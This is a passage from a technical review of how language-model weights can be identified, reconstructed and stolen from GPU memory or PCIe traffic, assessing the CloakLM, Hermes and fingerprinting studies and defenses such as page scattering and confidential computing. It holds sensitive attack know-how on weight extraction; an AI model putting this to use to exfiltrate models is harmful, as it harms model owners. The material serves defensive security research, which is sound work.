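modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, taking samples from the same positions in every model. This suggests that an analyst could identify a model from a memory image with most of its pages missing, provided they could work out which positions the surviving weights came from. Quantization is not necessarily an obstacle either. A version of Mistral 7B with roughly four bits per weight had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

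Someone can hide a copy from a weight-by-weight comparison by reordering the neurons in a layer, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Reordering would not affect GPUBreach's three statistics, but enlarging the weights on one side of a neuron and shrinking those on the other side would change them.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid both problems by multiplying the matrix that leads out of a group of neurons by the one that leads in, which cancels out the neurons' order and scale. They then subtract a component that independently trained models share and compare what remains. On small language models, this separated all 21 related pairs from 24 unrelated ones, including after such rearrangements. But the multiplication requires complete matrices with their elements in the right places, and these are not readily available in raw GPU memory.

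Thakur and Khoury call two models related only if their score is higher than that of every unrelated model in a comparison group. If the group has n independent models, the false-alarm rate is at most 1/(n + 1). Their test on public models used a group of seven, so the upper bound is one in eight. Each GPUBreach comparison has only three wrong families available, which would give an upper bound of one in four, although the actual rates may be much lower.

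### What a match provides

If the model in memory is a fine-tuned version of an open one, an analyst who identifies its family can look up much of what the raw bytes lack, including the architecture, the tensor shapes and usually the tokenizer. The original weights are also public. Fine-tuning often changes them very little, so the analyst can use them to check whether each tensor has been read correctly. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between Llama 2 7B and one of its fine-tuned versions. The analyst can get the developer's small changes only from the memory image.

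A proprietary model with no public relative has no reference weights, so comparing it with a library of open models can at best return no match. That result does not reveal the model's layer boundaries or architecture.

The owner of a proprietary model is in a better position because they have the reference. If they suspect a competitor is running a stolen copy, they could compare their own weights with an image of the competitor's memory, provided a court or an investigator can obtain one. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a weight fingerprint for protecting ownership, but for models distributed as files.

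Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so a match would not show which model was copied from the other. The owner would also need dated records. Weight comparisons also cannot detect a model trained from scratch to imitate the original's answers, because none of its weights come from the original.

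## Restoring the order of language-model weights in GPU memory: the CloakLM experiments

A few statistics per layer can be enough to recognize a model's family, but running the model requires every weight to be in the correct position. Finding the order is particularly hard for language models, because their layers usually have identical shapes and a layer's weights include no explicit record of its position in the network. The records in main memory that AI Psychiatry followed would give the order, but someone who has only an image of GPU memory doesn't have them.

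In *CloakLM*, published in June 2026, Jain and colleagues tested whether the placement of the weights in GPU memory reveals their order, and built a defense that changes the placement.

### How weights end up side by side

Yang (2026), in *When does fragmentation occur in the CUDA caching allocator?*, explains that PyTorch obtains GPU memory in contiguous segments and divides them into blocks for individual tensors. If no free block suits a tensor of 10 MiB or more, PyTorch requests a new segment of the tensor's size, rounded up to a multiple of 2 MiB. With the expandable segments option, it reserves one very long range of virtual addresses and adds physical memory at the end as needed, so large tensors can follow one another in the same range.

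Tensors of up to 1 MiB go into a separate pool. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 65 small tensors that rescale the values inside the network. Each takes up 8,192 bytes, so they would all fit in a single 2 MiB segment, away from the large matrices in their layers.

Many companies run language models with vLLM, an open-source serving program built on PyTorch. According to its source code, vLLM creates the layers on the GPU before copying the weights into them. The large tensors should therefore lie in memory in the order vLLM creates the layers, even if the model file stores them in a different order. This order isn't guaranteed, because vLLM may later convert the weights into a form that suits the GPU, which can move them.

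Jain and colleagues attribute some of the regularity to vLLM's block allocator. However, the paper they cite for this, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), describes blocks that hold the key-value cache and don't have to be contiguous. PyTorch's allocator is the more likely cause.

PyTorch's segments are contiguous in virtual memory, but a raw image of GPU memory is ordered by physical address. Jain and colleagues therefore measured how often contiguous virtual ranges were also physically contiguous. With the default settings, 91.41% of the ranges were for Llama 3.1 8B and 95.57% were for Qwen 3 14B. These measurements are the main evidence that a raw image keeps most of the weights together.

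### What the layout reveals

The large matrices of Llama 3.1 8B show how a regular layout can replace missing metadata. Each layer has an attention part, which takes information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. vLLM combines some of their matrices:

| Matrix | Shape | Size with 16-bit weights | Pages of 2 MiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: queries, keys and values | 6,144×4,096 | 48 MiB | 24 |
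| Attention: output | 4,096×4,096 | 32 MiB | 16 |
| Feed-forward: gate and up | 28,672×4,096 | 224 MiB | 112 |
| Feed-forward: down | 4,096×14,336 | 112 MiB | 56 |
| Whole layer | | 416 MiB | 208 |

Every size is a multiple of 2 MiB, so PyTorch doesn't have to add padding. If nothing disturbs the layout, the same sequence of sizes repeats 32 times. Someone who knows the architecture can calculate where each matrix begins and what shape it has, information that AI Psychiatry took from main memory.

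The sizes don't distinguish one layer from another. Every layer takes in and returns 4,096 numbers per token, so the model would still run if two layers were in the wrong order, but its answers would be wrong. In the default layout, the layers are stored in order, so their positions in memory show which layer is which.

### Hermes: order from data sent to the GPU

The earlier *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) recovered the order from traffic on PCIe, the connection between a computer's processor and its GPU. It rebuilt three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, a VGG and a ResNet. Each reconstruction needed only the traffic from classifying one image and took between 5 and 17 minutes. The rebuilt networks had the same accuracy as the originals on 10,000 test images.

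Besides weights, the traffic included GPU commands and kernels, the small programs that carry out each layer's calculation. Zhu and colleagues had studied known networks to learn which kernel belonged to which type of layer, so they could identify the layers of an unknown network by the kernels it used. Only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful, and many had arrived out of order, so the researchers had to sort them first.

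Hermes is strong evidence that unencrypted traffic can reveal a complete model, but weaker evidence that memory images can, because they show only where the data ended up.

### Rebuilding 16 Llama layers from an image

Jain and colleagues tested memory images on the L40S, an NVIDIA data-center GPU. (They call its memory HBM, but it is GDDR6, a different type.) They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had at least one input and its correct output. They grouped physically adjacent pages into larger pieces, then tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave the known output.

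With the default layout, they rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. They describe the largest as 16 Llama layers, half the number in Llama 3.1 8B, but the size doesn't fit. The number of weights in one layer is

4,096 × (6,144 + 4,096 + 28,672 + 14,336) + 2 × 4,096 = 218,112,000,

where the last term is for the two small tensors. Sixteen layers would have about 3.5 billion weights:

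| Contents | Size |
|---|---|
| 16 layers, 16-bit weights | 7.0 GB |
| 16 layers and both vocabulary tables, 16-bit weights | 9.1 GB |
| 16 layers, 32-bit weights | 14.0 GB |
| All 32 layers and both vocabulary tables, 16-bit weights | 16.1 GB |

(The vocabulary tables convert tokens into the numbers the network works with, and its results back into tokens.) None of these is 11 GB, the size of about 25 layers with 16-bit weights. Jain and colleagues may have used a different Llama model or counted other data, but they name only Llama 3.1 8B. Either way, the result falls short of the complete model.

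The time limit shows how much the search depended on the layout. If each of the 16 layers were intact but their order were unknown, there would be

16! = 16 × 15 × … × 1 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³

possible orders. Trying all of them in eight hours would require more than 700 million attempts per second. An L40S can read about 864 GB of its memory per second, so a single run through 7 GB of weights takes at least 8 milliseconds. That allows about 3.6 million runs in eight hours, roughly the number of ways to arrange ten pieces. The default layout must have left very few pieces to arrange, or suggested a nearly correct order from the start.

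Jain and colleagues don't report how many pieces there were, and the number can't be determined from the contiguity figure. Sixteen layers fill about 3,300 pages. If 91.41% of those pages had the same neighbor in physical memory as in virtual memory, there would be nearly 300 breaks, far too many to try every order of the pieces. Jain and colleagues probably either counted longer ranges or didn't have to try every order.

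The strength of the final check is also unclear. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so if the known output were a single token and wrong orders produced random tokens, about 28 of 3.6 million wrong orders would pass by chance. A match over a longer output would be convincing, but Jain and colleagues don't give the known output's length. They also report no accuracy or fidelity for the rebuilt language models.

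Oygenblik and colleagues consider it impossible to separate tensors in GPU memory without the records in main memory. Jain and colleagues disagree, but their experiment only partly settles the question. It supports the view that known shapes and a regular layout can replace those records. The attacker already knew the model's architecture, so the experiment doesn't show that the layout alone reveals an unknown one. For that claim, Jain and colleagues rely on earlier work, including Hermes.

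### Shuffling layers and scattering pages

The CloakLM defense creates the model's layers in random order when the serving program starts, so neighboring addresses no longer belong to consecutive layers. It then assigns the model's 2 MiB pages to random physical locations. The program keeps using the same virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into the new physical ones. PyTorch's designers already relied on this separation between virtual and physical addresses to combine scattered free blocks of memory. According to zdevito, PyTorch's allocator cannot move these blocks together, but NVIDIA's software can by changing the GPU's page tables.

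The remapping nearly eliminated physical contiguity in both models for which Jain and colleagues report it:

| Model | GPUs | Contiguous ranges, default | Contiguous ranges, CloakLM | Time to scatter the pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 91.41% | 2.38% | 1.58 seconds |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1 | 95.57% | 1.57% | 1.61 seconds |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2 | not reported | not reported | 2.81 seconds |
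| Qwen 3 30B, mixture of experts | 2 | not reported | not reported | 2.95 seconds |

The same search now failed within the same time limit, even for a 64 MB model, which is about a seventh the size of one Llama layer. A model of that size fills about 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32!, or roughly 2.6 × 10³⁵, ways. The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of pages that scattering even a small model's pages defeats a search that has to try complete arrangements.

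Scattering the pages once had no measurable effect on serving speed. This is plausible because the GPU reads large amounts of data from many parts of its memory at the same time and doesn't need neighboring pages to be physically adjacent. Operators can also repeat the scattering while the service is running, to stop an observer from combining several memory images. Each repeat briefly interrupts the service, so the effect on performance depends on how often they do it. In one passage, Jain and colleagues call the effect negligible when the scattering is repeated every 1,000 inference steps; in another, they give the interval as 1,500.

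CloakLM can also fill the PCIe link with harmless traffic, which delays copying but, unlike shuffling, doesn't make the copied data harder to use. This increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. It also slowed loading by 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds for the 30-billion-parameter one. Jain and colleagues put the loading delay at 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but their figures fit 1.1 seconds per billion parameters, or about half that per gigabyte if the weights are 16-bit.

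The researchers also tested CloakLM against Hermes in software. In PyTorch, they recorded the sequence, size and timing of transfers and used these records to simulate the PCIe traffic. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt a small image classifier exactly. When CloakLM shuffled the layers, the rebuilt classifier's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than guessing between its two categories.

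The simulation is limited evidence about the original attack, Hermes. Zhu and colleagues used the commands and kernels in the traffic to identify layers, but Jain and colleagues don't mention including these in the simulation. They also didn't test a language model against Hermes itself. They acknowledge that records of kernel launches could reveal the order of the layers, but argue that modern language-model servers expose little of this information because they mostly replay a prerecorded sequence.

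### How much protection the tests establish

Jain and colleagues set a demanding standard for the defense: rebuilding the model should cost more than training an equivalent one. They limited their test to eight hours, much less time than it takes to train a large language model. They tried only their own search, which was too slow, but another method might be fast enough. Nobody else appears to have tested the defense yet.

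The factorials also count only the orders a blind search would have to try. CloakLM moves pages without changing their contents, so a complete image still contains every weight. Encryption would make the bytes unreadable without a key, and cryptographers can estimate how much computation it would take to break. Jain and colleagues give no comparable lower bound on the work needed to defeat CloakLM, and they describe its purpose as making attacks harder rather than keeping the weights secret. They also didn't test whether the scattered pages would still reveal a model's family.

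CloakLM assumes that the computer running the model is trustworthy, including its operating system, its GPU drivers and its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Anyone who can read the mapping from virtual to physical pages can put the pages back in order, so CloakLM can't stop a dishonest administrator with that access or an intruder who has taken over the host. This is a significant limitation for companies that rent GPUs, because the cloud operator often controls the hypervisor.

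The CloakLM researchers describe their experiment as an attack based on "TunnelS", which they say copied a GPU's entire memory from another machine by using idle capacity on the PCIe link. They cite *TunneLs for Bootlegging* by Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), but the main attack in that paper is quite different.

Zhang and colleagues studied how NVIDIA GPUs translate virtual addresses into physical ones. Cloud companies can divide one GPU among several customers with a feature called Multi-Instance GPU. The researchers found that the divided parts still shared a cache for address translations. A program in one part could use this cache to send signals to a program in another by slowing some of the receiving program's memory accesses. The signal carried about 31 kilobits per second, with around 99.8% accuracy.

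At that speed, sending 7 GB of weights would take about three weeks. The sending program would also have to be running in the victim's part of the GPU already. Zhang and colleagues don't list recovering weights among their contributions. They did copy GPU memory in the laboratory, using a modified driver, to study address translation.

The 11 GB result therefore appears to be new in *CloakLM*. Jain and colleagues say that they used the same technique to obtain their memory images. If so, they controlled the driver, which they assume is trustworthy in their threat model. The experiment is still a reasonable test of what an image reveals, but it doesn't show that an outsider could obtain one.

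### Models split over several GPUs

The rebuilding experiment also avoided the problem of joining shards from several GPUs. How the shards fit together depends on how the serving program divided the model.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of complete layers. With two GPUs, one might hold the first 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and the other the last 16. Each GPU passes its results to the next, so rebuilding the model requires knowing the order of the GPUs and the order of the layers on each.

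Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices, so every GPU holds part of every layer. A 4,096×4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights takes up 32 MiB. Cutting it in half gives two 2,048×4,096 matrices if the cut is between rows, or two 4,096×2,048 matrices if it is between columns. Either way, each GPU holds 8,388,608 weights, or 16 MiB, so an analyst can't infer the direction of the cut from the size of a shard.

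A small matrix shows why the direction matters:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If the program cuts the matrix between columns, one GPU stores 1, 2, 5, 6 and the other stores 3, 4, 7, 8. Someone who assumed a cut between rows would join the shards end to end and get 1, 2, 5, 6 as the first row and 3, 4, 7, 8 as the second, with half of the numbers in the wrong place.

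Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* describes a "column-wise" style that divides a layer's outputs. The name can be misleading, because PyTorch stores the weights for each output as a row, so this style cuts between rows in memory.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which replace the feed-forward part of a layer with several alternatives called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token. Different GPUs can hold different experts. Mixtral, for example, has eight experts per layer, so each of two GPUs might hold four. All eight have the same shape, but the router selects them by number, so putting them in the wrong order would send tokens to the wrong experts.

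When a program splits the combined gate and up matrix across two GPUs, each receives half of the gate weights followed by half of the up weights. Joining the two shards end to end would produce gate, up, gate, up instead of all the gate weights followed by all the up weights. A shard can also be mistaken for a different matrix of the same size. In Llama 3.1 8B, half of the combined matrix is 112 MiB, the same size as a complete down matrix.

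### What joining the shards requires

Developers have to solve the same problem when they save a model from one group of GPUs and load it onto another. They have all the metadata, and their tools rely on several pieces of it. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* describes saving each shard with the shape of the complete tensor, the shard's position within it and a key that identifies the tensor. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a similar system that records the tensor's name, its complete shape and how the program divided it.

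For the 4,096×4,096 matrix, such a record would identify a shard as part of a particular layer's attention output and give the dimensions of the full matrix and the shard's starting position, such as row 2,048 and column 0. The starting position and the shard's own shape together determine which part of the matrix it covers, and the weights themselves contain none of this information.

Lian, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Checkpointing*, describe four ways in which a training program can spread a tensor over GPUs. Each requires a different operation to restore it:

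| What the GPUs hold | How to restore the tensor |
|---|---|
| One GPU holds the whole tensor | Use it as it is |
| Several GPUs hold identical copies | Keep one copy |
| Each GPU holds a different part | Join the parts along the correct dimension |
| GPUs hold copies that they updated separately | Average the copies |

The last case arises during training, but a serving program can use any of the first three, often within the same layer. Choosing the wrong operation is easy to notice when the resulting tensor has the wrong size, but not when the size is right and only the contents are wrong.

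The tool also has to remove padding, the extra values that some programs add to give shards convenient sizes. Otherwise, the padding would end up among the weights and shift everything after it. Lian and colleagues note that loading ordinary saved shards onto a different number of GPUs can fail because the names and shapes no longer match.

Some training programs make the boundaries even less obvious. *ByteCheckpoint* gives the example of a 3×2 tensor divided evenly between two GPUs. Each GPU holds three of the six numbers, or one and a half rows, so neither shard is a rectangular part of the original.

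An image of GPU memory alone provides the weights without labels showing how the serving program divided the model. The program needs this information to run the model, so main memory may contain it. Someone who recognizes the program and the model can probably predict much of the arrangement, since both usually follow published conventions. A modified program or an unknown architecture would make this harder.

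Neither *CloakLM* nor *AI Psychiatry* reports rebuilding a model from the memory images of several GPUs. Jain and colleagues ran two models on two GPUs, but only to measure serving speed and the time needed to scatter the pages. Their 11 GB result is therefore weak evidence about the largest language models, which need many GPUs. They expect contiguity to fall as much with several GPUs as it did with one, because CloakLM scatters the pages on each GPU independently.

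### What GPU confidential computing protects

Confidential computing is a stronger defense against most of these attackers because it restricts access to the weights instead of disguising their layout. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, examines how it works on NVIDIA's H100. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU encrypts that machine's main memory. The virtual machine encrypts weights before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival. Someone recording the PCIe link would capture encrypted weights, so an attack like Hermes could not read them directly from the traffic.

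The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, but access controls prevent other software, including the host's operating system and hypervisor, from reading them. CloakLM, by contrast, assumes that the operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy. This is the most important difference between the two approaches for a company that doesn't trust its cloud operator.

Access controls don't protect against someone who reads the memory chips directly. The H100's threat model excludes such attacks. HBM sits inside the same package as the GPU, and Gu and colleagues think that opening the package to probe the memory is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as additional protection against this attack, because someone reading the chips would find scattered pages. Physical probing is much less likely than an attack through software, so CloakLM adds relatively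 little if confidential computing covers the whole system.

| Attacker | CloakLM | Confidential computing on the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Records traffic between processor and GPU | Shuffles the layers and slows copying | Encrypts the weights in transit |
| Tries to read GPU memory from other software or another device | Scatters the pages | Blocks access |
| Probes the memory chips directly | Scatters the pages | Offers no protection, since the weights are unencrypted |
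| Controls the hypervisor | Offers no protection | Blocks access |
| Controls the virtual machine that runs the model | Offers no protection | Offers no protection |

Confidential computing often doesn't cover the whole system. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because their machine didn't support the feature across several. According to Jain and colleagues, newer NVIDIA systems also encrypt the links between GPUs within a rack, but not the network between racks. Part of the system is exposed if a model's shards are on several racks or if one machine lacks the feature. Jain and colleagues also cite a slowdown of about 10% to 20%, which they say discourages companies from using confidential computing.

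The confidential virtual machine is the other weak point. It holds the weights before they reach the GPU and has the privileges needed to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can undermine the GPU's protection as well. They list flaws that researchers have found in the AMD and Intel technologies that protect these virtual machines. The manufacturers have to fix these flaws through updates.
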